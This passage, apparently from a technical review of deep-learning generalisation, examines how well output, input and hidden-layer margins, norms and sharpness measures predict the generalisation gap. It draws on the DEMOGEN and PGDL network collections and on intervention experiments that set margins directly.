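The best measures were based on *sharpness*, which is how easily small changes to the weights worsen the network's fit to its training data. The highest-scoring measure is based on the most damaging direction of change, with the change to each weight measured relative to that weight's size. The smaller the change needed to raise training error to 10%, the sharper the network.

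In the table, τ and Ψ are averages over the five CIFAR-10 runs, and the CMI scores come from one run.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse output margin | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.49 | 4.2 |
| The same, over the margin | −0.57 | −0.47 | 4.8 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, adjusted for depth | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| The same, over the margin | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
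| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| The same, over the margin | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| Worst-case sharpness, combined with a weight norm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.51 | 5.4 |

(The inverse margin has positive scores in the paper's main results and negative ones in its appendix. The positive signs are probably correct. They match the authors' conclusion that larger margins go with better generalisation, and they fit the way most scores shift when a norm is divided by the margin.)

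The output margin alone is a weak predictor, with a Ψ of 0.12 in tests by Jiang and colleagues. The true generalisation gap with random noise of 10 percentage points added scored slightly better, at 0.14. The tiny differences in training loss that remained after the common stopping rule also scored 0.14.

The average combines very different values of ψ for the inverse margin, including 0.75 for changes in depth, −0.21 for weight decay and −0.59 for dropout. The dropout value was negative because networks with more dropout had smaller gaps but also smaller output margins.

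Dividing by spectral norms, the correction closest to the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, made the rankings much worse. The resulting measure was wrong more often than right for all seven settings. This is partly because dropout usually narrows the generalisation gap while making the weights larger. Deeper networks also had smaller gaps here, but their margins are divided by a product of more norms. The CMI score of 4.8 doesn't show that the measure ranks networks correctly, since a consistently backward ranking is also informative.

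Frobenius norms look better only after an adjustment. Their product divided by the margin had a Ψ of 0.13. Taking the d-th root of the product and multiplying it by d, where d is the number of layers, raised Ψ to 0.39. This adjustment can't change the ranking among networks of equal depth, so the whole improvement comes from comparisons between networks of different depths, where ψ rose from −0.91 to 0.88.

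In each of the three pairs in the table, the margin itself makes hardly any difference, so how well a weight-normalised margin ranks networks depends almost entirely on the norm.

The scores on SVHN were similar: Ψ was −0.40 for spectral norms over the margin, 0.39 for adjusted Frobenius norms over the margin and 0.52 for the best sharpness measure. Stopping training earlier changed the scores more than changing the dataset did, and it also changed the order of the measures. When training on CIFAR-10 stopped at a loss of 0.1, the best sharpness measure fell to 0.26, below the path norm at 0.35.

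### Worst cases instead of averages

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. Suppose a measure predicts the wrong direction 5% of the time in each of 19 comparisons and every time in the twentieth. Its average error is only about 10%, but it fails as an explanation of generalisation, because a correct theory shouldn't be reliably wrong anywhere within its scope.

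The experiments used 10,000 networks, with ten random seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and training set size. Each comparison is between two combinations that differ in one setting, such as depth 2 against depth 3. The *sign-error* is the share of network pairs for which a measure wrongly predicts whether the generalisation gap rises or falls, with more weight on pairs whose gaps clearly differ. A measure's robust score is its highest sign-error over all comparisons.

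They also discarded comparisons in which the generalisation gaps were too close to tell apart with 10,000 test images, which the 2019 study did not do. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width remained. The low scores for width in 2019, including the output margin's 0.10, may therefore largely reflect noise in the gaps.

Eight of the 24 measures included the output margin, and like all the others, each had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. A score on which everything fails equally can't separate good measures from bad ones, so Dziugaite and colleagues also looked at the settings one by one:

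- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some based on Frobenius norms failed for small, shallow networks, because the norms grew with the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same kind of growth.
- Measures based on norms did better than the rest when the learning rate changed.
- Changes in depth defeated many measures in most comparisons. On CIFAR-10, none had an average much better than a coin flip.
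- Most measures also did badly on width for CIFAR-10. The path norm over the margin was one of the better ones.

As in the 2019 comparison, spectral measures did badly on average and path norms did well. But the new pool, unlike the earlier one, had no networks trained with dropout or weight decay. The output margin had been most misleading on those two settings, so the new test couldn't show those failures.

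When Dziugaite and colleagues used each measure to predict the size of the generalisation gap, many had a lower worst-case error than a constant guess, and those based on path norms were among the best.

The support vector machine is an example of how a measure can predict well without being a cause. One can bound its test error using the length of its weight vector, which is the inverse of the margin. But doubling that vector after training changes neither the boundary nor the test error. The length is informative only because of how training chose it, and it stops being informative once someone changes it by other means.

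### Changing the optimiser while test error stays put

Zhang and Louis reversed the test by looking for changes in training that leave test error almost the same and checking whether the measures stay the same too. Their main example is the path norm. To compute it, they multiply the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, add up the products and take the square root. They also divide the result by the square root of the number of training examples. Many researchers consider the path norm the best of the norms because it doesn't change when one ReLU layer is rescaled and the next layer undoes the rescaling.

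Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50s on between 100 and 50,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST. Under gradient descent with momentum, at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. The path norm divided by the margin followed the same pattern at about a tenth of the size. With Adam at the same learning rate, the values dropped to around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. When Adam's learning rate was lowered to 0.001, the values rose to between 100,000 and a million, then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error hardly differed between the three settings.

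The trend can also reverse direction when the learning rate changes. With 10,000 images, the path norm rose with the share of wrong labels at one of Adam's two learning rates and fell at the other. Only the first result fits the expectation that harder data gives a larger path norm.

Zhang and Louis criticise measures that change by orders of magnitude when a change in the optimiser doesn't affect generalisation. One could reply that a tenfold change in learning rate is not very small, and that a good measure should react to the optimiser because it influences which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis accept this where the change affects generalisation. Their criticism matters for any pool that mixes learning rates, as two of the three DEMOGEN pools do.

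The inverse output margin was much less sensitive to training settings than the path norm. On CIFAR-10 with Adam, it declined smoothly as the training set grew at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.01 it stalled partway before falling again. For a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, it declined steadily with momentum but had a bump at around 1,000 examples with Adam. Accuracy showed neither the stall nor the bump. During training, the inverse margin fell quickly under both optimisers and then levelled off, at a slightly higher value for Adam. These changes in the shape of the curves were far milder than the path norm's swings, so most of the instability of the path norm divided by the margin comes from the norm.

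However, a measure can be stable and still predict the generalisation gap poorly. The number of weights was the most stable measure, because training doesn't change it, but its Ψ in the 2019 comparison was −0.15.

Zhang and Louis also prove that some instability is unavoidable for measures that depend on the size of the weights. Normalisation layers can make a network's function independent of the overall scale of its weights. For such networks, they construct two training schedules that produce the same function at every step, while the weights in one grow exponentially larger than in the other. Output and input margins depend only on the function, so they must be identical in the two runs, but a path norm can differ enormously.

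### Combining two quantities in one number

Dividing a norm by a margin is only one way to combine them, so the two could still be informative together even if their ratio scores poorly. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about sharpness and weight norms in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. Fixed combinations of those two measures had scored only 0.36 and 0.40 in the 2019 comparison. They kept the measures separate and ranked two networks only when one was lower on both. With suitable choices of sharpness and norm measures, this approach explained the gap well in many settings, but not all.

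None of Cheng and colleagues' sixteen pairs includes a margin, but one of their complexity measures is closely related to it. The *function norm* takes the class scores for a set of examples, subtracts each example's average score, and computes the overall size of what remains. With two classes, this is the square root of the summed squared output margins, divided by √2. Cheng and colleagues treat a *larger* function norm as a sign of a larger gap, whereas larger margins are usually expected to indicate a smaller one. They found the function norm more robust than the three norms computed from the weights. The conflict is smaller than it seems, since large scores don't imply a large distance to the boundary, but it is another reason not to read a large raw output margin as a sign of good generalisation.

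### How far the criticism reaches hidden margins

These tests all concern output margins. Hidden and input margins also depend on how fast the score difference changes at their layer, so two networks whose output margins are similar because training stopped at the same loss can still have very different hidden margins.

Some evidence suggests that this sensitivity matters. The 2019 comparison includes a measure called the input gradient norm, which, judging by its name, is how fast the network's output or loss changes with the pixels. Its Ψ was 0.34, against 0.12 for the inverse output margin, and its ψ was positive for all seven settings. It resembles the part of the input margin that the output margin lacks, though it isn't itself an input margin.

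Zhang and Louis mention the 2018 work as a possible answer to their criticism, since it models the whole margin distribution, but they reply that their tests already cover normalised and margin-aware measures. The margin measures they tested use a single percentile of the output margins, so the tests don't show whether the criticism applies to distributions at hidden layers. Total-variance normalisation also prevents the kind of rescaling in their proof from changing the hidden margins.

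The criticism of the experimental design applies to Jiang et al. (2018), who reported R² only for whole pools of networks in which several settings varied at once. DEMOGEN would allow the stricter test, because its networks cover every combination of the listed settings. Mouton instead applied the one-setting τ to input and hidden margins on the PGDL networks, and found that in many cases large margins were not strongly linked to good generalisation.

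## Whether the result carries over to other architectures and datasets

Jiang et al. (2018) fitted and tested their regression on two architectures and two closely related datasets, and the networks in each pool differed in training accuracy. The PGDL competition produced a more varied collection of networks with nearly the same training accuracy. Researchers have used this collection to repeat the regression, to rank networks by their margins without a regression, and to test improved versions of the margin.

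### The PGDL networks

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) set out the competition's rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants wrote a program that takes a trained network and its training images and returns a number that should be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers removed the dropout layers and did not reveal the optimiser, but a program could still determine a network's depth and width. They ranked each entry by its CMI score.

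Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2 (there is no Task 3). Tasks 4 and 5 stayed on the organisers' server and supplied the scores for a public leaderboard. Tasks 6 to 9 decided the winner. Mouton gives the size of each task and the range of test accuracies.

| Task | Networks | Architecture | Images | Training images | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 66.8 to 86.3 |
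| 2 | 54 | Network in Network | SVHN (house numbers) | 73,257 | 70.3 to 95.1 |
| 4 | 96 | Fully convolutional, batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | 36,000 | 53.9 to 67.9 |
| 5 | 64 | Fully convolutional, no normalisation | CINIC-10 | 36,000 | 25.3 to 66.7 |
| 6 | 96 | Network in Network | Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | 58.4 to 73.9 |
| 7 | 48 | Network in Network | Oxford Pets | 3,680 | 44.8 to 51.8 |
| 8 | 64 | VGG-like | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 90.4 to 93.6 |
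| 9 | 32 | Network in Network | CIFAR-10, augmented | 50,000 | 84.4 to 93.1 |

All 550 networks are plain stacks of layers, without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. The VGG-like networks shrink the image between groups of convolutional layers and end with fully connected layers. Network in Network averages each filter's activations over the whole image near the end, which greatly reduces the number of weights. The fully convolutional networks keep the image at full size until a similar averaging step.

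The organisers trained each network to a fixed loss, low enough that every network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. Mouton and colleagues point out that ranking the networks by generalisation gap is therefore almost the same as ranking them by test accuracy. The two rankings are most likely to differ in Task 8, where test accuracies span only 3.2 points and training accuracies could differ by up to one point.

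PGDL also has only one network per combination of settings, so a held-out network can't have a repeat run among the networks used for fitting. Most of the held-out networks in DEMOGEN probably had one.

### Refitting the regression on each task

Mouton repeated the regression of Jiang et al. (2018) separately on each task. He measured margins at the input and at the first, middle and last convolutional layers, with total-variance normalisation, and took the logarithms of the usual five statistics. Some networks in Tasks 1 and 8 have only two convolutional layers, so he left out the middle layer there. He fitted the coefficients to two-thirds of a task's networks, tested them on the other third, and averaged R² over 15 such splits.

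He then repeated the whole procedure with only two statistics per layer, the third quartile and the upper fence. The table gives held-out R² for both versions.

| Task | Networks fitted / held out | Input, five statistics | Hidden, five | Both, five | Input, two statistics | Hidden, two | Both, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 / 32 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 36 / 18 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
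| 4 | 64 / 32 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 42 / 22 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −1.15 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 64 / 32 | −0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | −0.13 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 32 / 16 | 0.06 | −0.27 | −0.39 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 42 / 22 | −0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 21 / 11 | −0.27 | 0.24 | −2,215 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

On Tasks 1, 2 and 4, the hidden margins predict about as well as they did on DEMOGEN. This is good evidence for the original result, because differences in training accuracy and repeat runs can't explain it.

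The worst scores come from overfitting. With all five statistics from four layers, Mouton fitted 21 coefficients (20 plus a constant) to the 21 networks of Task 9. The formula can then usually match all 21 exactly, whatever the statistics are, and its predictions for other networks can be wildly wrong. The score of −2,215 is an average over splits with a standard deviation of nearly 8,000, so a few splits with extremely low scores probably account for most of it. With two statistics per layer, the same networks give an R² of 0.80.

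Dropping three of the five statistics also fixed the poor result on Task 5 and barely worsened the results on Tasks 1, 2 and 4. Mouton seems to have chosen the two he kept by looking at the coefficients of the first version, which used the same networks, so the second version's results may be slightly inflated.

Results on Tasks 7 and 8 remain poor, at 0.38 and 0.30 for the hidden layers. Mouton suspects that the networks in these tasks are too similar in test accuracy. If predictions are typically off by 0.8 points, R² is about 0.97 when the networks' accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, but only 0.36 when it is 1 point.

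Noise in the test accuracies also matters more when the range is narrow. If the test set for Task 7 is about as large as its training set, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the whole task spans only 7 points.

This explanation fits Task 8 better than Task 7. The regression works on Task 9, even though the accuracies there span 8.7 points, not much more than in Task 7, and there are fewer networks to fit. Something else about Task 7 must make its networks hard to predict.

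In PGDL, input margins alone predict the generalisation gap well only on Tasks 2 and 4, and adding them to the hidden margins usually makes little difference. Most of the predictive power in DEMOGEN also came from the hidden layers.

Mouton fitted new coefficients for every task, so these results don't show whether one formula could work for flowers, pets and house numbers. Yak and colleagues fitted single predictors across many training sets, but those sets were all variations of one spiral pattern.

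### Ranking by the average margin

Someone choosing between a handful of networks has no data to fit a regression to, so the simplest alternative is to prefer the network with the largest average margin. Mouton tested this on every task with four ways of choosing the hidden layers. The table gives Kendall's τ between average margin and test accuracy, so a positive value means networks with larger margins tend to have higher test accuracy.

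| Task | Input | First hidden layer | Last convolutional layer | Average of first, middle and last | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 8 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
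| 9 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.51 means that about 75% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.24 means about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The first hidden layer is best on average, but the last layer is much better for Task 1 and almost useless for Tasks 4 and 5. Without test accuracies, a user can't tell which layer to use. Mouton chose the first layer after seeing the results on all eight tasks, so even the average of 0.51 partly depends on hindsight.

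Task 4 shows how much the regression had contributed. The regression used separate coefficients for the first, middle and last layers and reached an R² of 0.93. A plain average over the same three layers has a τ of only 0.18, although the first layer alone has 0.80. The regression can give the layers different weights, or even opposite signs, whereas the average weights them equally.

Input margins look weaker when measured by CMI score, averaging 4.4 out of 100, compared with 16.7 for the first hidden layer and between 7.1 and 9.7 for the other choices. On Task 2, the input and the first hidden layer have nearly the same τ (0.68 and 0.70), but their CMI scores are 6.1 and 37.1.

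### The same setting, opposite results

When only one training setting changed at a time on Task 2, input margins ranked the networks almost perfectly for dropout (0.93) and depth (1.00), little better than chance for weight decay (0.11), and slightly worse than chance for batch size (−0.15). Most of their high τ therefore came from dropout and depth. Hidden margins at the first layer scored at least 0.59 on all four settings.

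Hidden margins are just as uneven across tasks, though. The table gives their one-setting τ for the settings easiest to compare. The averages in the last two columns also include other settings, such as width.

| Task | Learning rate | Batch size | Weight decay | Dropout | Depth | Average, first hidden layer | Average, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not varied | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
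| 2 | not varied | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.25 | not varied | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.69 | not varied | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.53 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| 7 | not varied | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| 9 | not varied | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

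Hidden margins improve on output margins in some respects. In the 2019 comparison, output margins ranked networks backwards when dropout or weight decay changed. Hidden margins never rank them backwards when weight decay changes, and when dropout changes they clearly do so only on Task 6. The comparison is rough because the two sets of networks are different, but it suggests that dividing by the gradient corrects part of the problem.

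No setting is reliable on every task. Hidden margins almost always identify which of two networks has the better amount of dropout on Task 2, but they are wrong about three times out of four on Task 6. Both tasks use Network in Network, so architecture can't fully explain the difference. Results for depth are also inconsistent. A measurement at the first layer captures the effect of adding later layers surprisingly well on Tasks 1 and 2, but gets it backwards on Task 8.

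Mouton concludes that successful prediction depends more on the combination of architecture and dataset than on which setting changes. He adds that the settings may interact in ways that changing one at a time can't reveal. If the dataset matters this much, good results on one are a poor guide to the next.

### More exact distances hardly help

One possible cause is the Taylor formula, whose errors vary from network to network. To check, Mouton recomputed the margins with his version of DeepFool, once with full steps and once with the more exact quarter steps. All three methods used the same training images.

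| Average over the eight tasks | Taylor | DeepFool, full steps | DeepFool, quarter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input margin, τ | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| First hidden layer, τ | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Input margin, CMI | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| First hidden layer, CMI | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.1 |

Using the closest boundary points raised τ by at most about 0.10, for input margins on Task 5, and lowered it from 0.03 to −0.16 on Task 1. Measurement error is therefore not the main problem. If anything, the distance to the nearest boundary seems to be the wrong thing to measure at the input. Mouton later did better with constrained margins, which ignore most directions.

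### Margins on mixed images

The winners of the competition, Natekar and Sharma (2020), tried a different change in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. They measured margins at images that the network had not seen, arguing that two networks can keep the training images equally far from the boundary and still treat nearby images quite differently. To make the new images, they averaged pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel. A network that has learned something general about cats should still recognise the average of two cat photographs, even though it is not a realistic cat.

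They measured hidden margins at these mixed images with the Taylor formula and total-variance normalisation, and scored each network by its average margin, with no regression. On SVHN, the CMI score rose from 40.0 with ordinary images to 47.3 with mixed ones. On the CIFAR-10 networks of Task 1, it fell from 1.9 to 1.1, so both versions failed there.

They also tried ordinary augmentation, such as flipping images, zooming in and changing the contrast. Margins on these images scored 44.6 on SVHN, but the network's loss on augmented images scored only 6.6. So the margins contained information that the network's performance on the same kind of images did not.

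The winner was a different measure, the network's error rate on mixed images multiplied by the *Davies–Bouldin index*. This index compares the spread within each class with the distance between classes in a layer's activations. A high index means the classes overlap. The CMI scores on the final tasks were as follows.

| Measure | Task 6, flowers | Task 7, pets | Task 8, clothing | Task 9, CIFAR-10 | Average |
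|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 44.0 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 25.9 | 22.9 |
| Margins on mixed images | 11.5 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 13.9 |
| Margins on augmented images | 8.7 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 | 9.3 |

The winning entry owes most of its lead over mixed-image margins to the flowers. Without Task 6, the averages would be 15.9 and 14.7.

Natekar and Sharma also report that 1% of the training images is enough for reasonable estimates. Using this sample takes much less computation than measuring a margin for every image, but 1% of the flower photographs is only about 20 images, fewer than the number of kinds of flower.

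### A bound for hidden margins

None of the measures described so far comes with a guarantee. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound that applies to margins at a hidden layer and uses it to choose a new normalisation.

The normalisation relies on *k-variance*, which is computed from two random groups of k examples from the same class. Each example in the first group is paired with one in the second so that the total distance between partners' activations at the chosen layer is as small as possible. The k-variance is the average distance between partners over many such draws.

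A class can consist of several tight clusters and still have a low k-variance, even when its ordinary variance is high. If half of a class has an activation of 0 and the other half has 10, the standard deviation is 5. Two groups of four drawn from that class might be (0, 0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 0, 10). When the examples are matched across groups, three pairs are 0 apart and one is 10 apart, so the average distance is 2.5. With larger groups, the imbalance tends to be a smaller share of the total, and the k-variance shrinks.

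The bound follows from this matching. Suppose partners are on average 0.5 apart, and the output margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance. The average output margins of the two groups can then differ by at most 1. If two random samples of a class must look this similar, the training examples can't be much more favourable than new ones. With high probability,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with output margin at most γ) + (average over classes of L × V / γ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

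V is the k-variance of a class, where k is the number of training examples in that class. L is the fastest rate at which the output margin can change with the activations, m is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. In the example, L × V is 1, so a threshold γ of 10 adds 10 percentage points to the bound. A second version of the bound replaces the output margin with the Taylor estimate of the hidden margin, which previously had no bound of its own.

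One weak point in applying the theorem is that it treats the layers before the chosen one as fixed in advance, but training adjusts them on the same images used to measure the k-variance. Their activations may therefore cluster more tightly for those images than for new ones, which would make the measured k-variance too small.

The other weak point is L, which no efficient method finds exactly for ReLU networks. Chuang and colleagues instead use the largest gradient they see on the training data, which can only underestimate it. For hidden margins they set L to 1, because the Taylor estimate changes at about that rate almost everywhere. But the estimate can jump where two linear regions meet. If the score difference is 4 and its slope changes from 1 to 2 at that point, the estimated distance falls from 4 to 2. The true L can then be far larger than 1. The theorem therefore motivates the normalisation,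 but its guarantee does not apply to the measured values.

### What k-variance adds to total variance

Chuang and colleagues tested their margins on all eight tasks, using the median margin of a sample of training images. They report that their measures beat the earlier margin measures on six, but that count uses the best of four new measures for each task, and the best one varies from task to task. It is fairer to compare measures that differ only in their normalisation.

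| Margin measure | First layer, average CMI | Deep layer, average CMI |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden margin, no normalisation | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| Hidden margin, total variance | 17.3 | 15.2 |
| Hidden margin, k-variance | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| Output margin, k-variance | 14.0 | 10.4 |

(The deep layer is the eighth convolutional layer, or the deepest one in smaller networks.)

On average, k-variance does about as well as the simpler total variance. At the first layer it scores higher on only two of the eight tasks, with a large gain on SVHN and small losses on nearly all the others. K-variance helps output margins much more. They averaged 5.3 without normalisation and only 2.4 with spectral norms.

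Total-variance normalisation matters much more here than in the regression of Jiang et al. (2018), where removing it hardly hurt. With a single median per layer, normalisation nearly triples the score at the deep layer.

Chuang et al. and Mouton measured almost the same thing at the first layer with total-variance normalisation, one using medians and the other means. Their CMI scores are within four points of each other on seven tasks, but on Task 1 they are 19.2 and 9.2. The scores agree less well at deep layers, where small choices in the measurement evidently matter. The networks in Task 5 have only four or six convolutional layers, so both studies used the deepest one, but one found a score of 16.7 and the other 0.1.

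### Why scores fell on the final tasks

Many entries did much worse on the final tasks than on the leaderboard. Mouton reports a drop of 41% for the winners and 76% for the runners-up, citing the organisers' review, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021). He interprets the drop as severe overfitting to the development tasks.

The 41% fall matches a comparison between the winners' best score in each phase, but those scores came from different measures. On Tasks 4 and 5 their best measure was margins on mixed images, at 38.9. On the final tasks it was the winning measure, at 22.9. Reading the 41% as a fall in the winning measure is misleading, because that measure averaged 23.9 on Tasks 4 and 5 and so barely fell. The mixed-image margins fell by 64%, to 13.9.

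Scores for margin measures that nobody had tuned for the competition fell just as sharply. The next table compares average CMI scores on the four earlier tasks with those on the four final tasks.

| Measure | Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Tasks 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Margins on mixed images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Margins on augmented images | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| First-layer margins, total variance (Chuang and colleagues) | 26.1 | 8.5 |
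| First-layer margins, total variance (Mouton) | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| First-layer margins, k-variance | 27.3 | 7.6 |

Total-variance normalisation dates from 2018, before these tasks existed, so tuning can't explain why its score fell from about 25 to about 8. The generalisation gap must be harder to predict from margins on the final tasks. Entrants may well have overfitted too, but the size of the fall isn't evidence that they did.

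In *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*, Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020) attribute the difficulty of the final phase to its larger number of classes. Two of the final tasks do have more classes, with 102 kinds of flower and 37 breeds of pet, but the other two have only ten each. The flower and pet tasks also have few training images per class (20 and about 100, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10), so PGDL can't separate the effect of many classes from that of little data. On Task 8 the difficulty is probably the narrow range of accuracies. On Task 9, which uses CIFAR-10 again, first-layer margins still score about 24.

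Before the final phase, Lassance and colleagues also found that two of their own measures, neither based on margins, did well on the public tasks but not on Tasks 4 and 5.

The split between tasks also affects how to interpret later results. Chuang and colleagues combined k-variance margins with accuracy on mixed images and beat the winning entry on five of the eight tasks. Four of those were Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5, and they won the fifth by 0.02. Over the final tasks, their combination averages 10.7, less than half the winner's score.

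The organisers released all the networks after the competition, and Mouton complains that later work no longer kept the final tasks apart. The highest average he found on the final tasks is 24.2, for a measure by Schiff and colleagues that tracks how accuracy changes as the mixing proportions vary. Zhang and colleagues' test on artificial images does better than that measure on the four earlier tasks, with an average of 50.9, and on Tasks 8 and 9. But they reported no scores for the flowers and pets, because there were too few images to adapt the image generator properly. Predicting the gap without holding back test data would be most useful when images are that scarce.

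### Beyond small convolutional networks

PGDL widens the range of datasets more than the range of architectures. Its networks have at most 12 convolutional layers, and its images are at most 32 pixels wide. Mouton left out larger architectures such as ResNets because of the compute they require. These results therefore give no direct evidence about transformers or language models.

Research on adversarial examples gives some indirect evidence about input margins in larger image classifiers. Mouton describes two comparisons on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Su and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool, so larger input margins went with worse accuracy. Rozsa and colleagues compared eight networks and found the opposite. Their disagreement fits the mixed record of input margins on PGDL, but it isn't evidence about hidden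 margins.

Chuang and colleagues measured hidden margins in Wide-ResNets. With k-variance normalisation, the margins clearly separated a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. They were also smaller on the datasets with higher test error, CIFAR-10 (12.9%) and SVHN (5.3%), than on MNIST (0.7%). These comparisons, like the similar ones by Bartlett and colleagues, are easy tests of whether margins predict generalisation.

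All the PGDL scores also concern generalisation to new images of the same kind as the training images. A network can do well on those and badly on photographs from another camera or country, so a high PGDL score is no evidence that margins would predict failure on such photographs.

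## What happens when the margin is changed on purpose

The margins of the networks in DEMOGEN and PGDL were a by-product of training. Settings such as dropout and weight decay can affect both the margins and the generalisation gap directly, so margins may predict the gap without influencing it.

Zhang and Louis argue that it is hard to tell whether any generalisation measure reflects a cause of generalisation until we understand why small changes in training shift so many of these measures. They point to linear regression, where a weight norm can level off or keep changing as the training set grows, depending on which solution the training method favours. The method could then affect both the norm and the test error without either affecting the other.

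A more direct test is to set the margin and see whether test accuracy changes with it. Farhang and colleagues did this for weight-normalised output margins. They asked whether these margins always, or ever, have a causal effect on generalisation.

### Setting the margin in three steps

Their method applies to ReLU networks without constant offsets:

1. Rescale every training input to the same length. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so its length becomes √784 = 28.
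2. Choose a target α and train with a squared loss that is zero only when the score of the correct class is α and all the other scores are 0. The output margin is then α.
3. After every training step, rescale each layer's weights to a fixed Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a layer with d units, the norm is √d.

Fixing the weight norms stops the network from reaching a higher target just by growing its weights. A network that then reaches zero loss has a Frobenius-normalised margin of exactly α on every training example.

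The method controls spectrally normalised margins only loosely. A layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 units has a Frobenius norm of about 71, but its spectral norm can be anything from 1 to 71.

### Large margins on random labels

Bartlett and colleagues found larger spectrally normalised margins on true labels than on random ones. Farhang and colleagues reversed this order. They trained two five-layer networks, each 5,000 units wide, on 1,000 MNIST digits. They set the target output to 1 for the network with true labels and 100 for the network with random labels. Both networks classified their training images perfectly.

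The network trained on random labels had the larger margins, even after spectral normalisation. Its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the other network. (In the earlier comparison without weight control, the true-label network's accuracy is 81% in a figure caption but 88% in the appendix.)

This result is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which only sets an upper limit on the test error, but it shows how loose that limit is here. Nobody can predict random labels, so any classifier gets about 90% of them wrong, and the limit for the random-label network must be at least that high. The true-label network has smaller normalised margins, so its limit must be higher still, yet its actual test error was 19%.

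### Twin networks with the same margins

Replacing true labels with random ones changes the training data as well as the margins. In another experiment, Farhang and colleagues compared two networks on the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST digits. Both had two layers and the same target margin. One trained on the 500 digits alone, while the other also had to fit 1,000 digits with random labels.

The two networks had almost the same Frobenius-normalised margins on the 500 shared digits, but the first reached 81% test accuracy and the second 35%. Measuring margins on the extra digits as well would not have identified the worse network, because its target was the same for those digits.

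Any formula that uses only the Frobenius-normalised margins on the 500 digits gives both networks nearly the same number. If the formula is a valid upper limit for every setting of the weights, that number must be about 65% or more.

A third experiment uses no deliberately wrong labels, so it avoids the objection that nobody trains networks on them. The researchers drew random weights for a seven-layer network until it correctly classified five MNIST digits as 0 or 1. They then trained a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's outputs on those digits almost exactly. The two networks had the same margins and weight norms, but the first got its weights from random sampling and the second from gradient-based training.

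Farhang and colleagues made 1,000 such pairs at each of several widths. At some widths, the average test accuracies of the sampled and trained networks clearly differed. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for photographs of dogs and ships. They suggest that sampling and training favour different solutions among those that fit the data.

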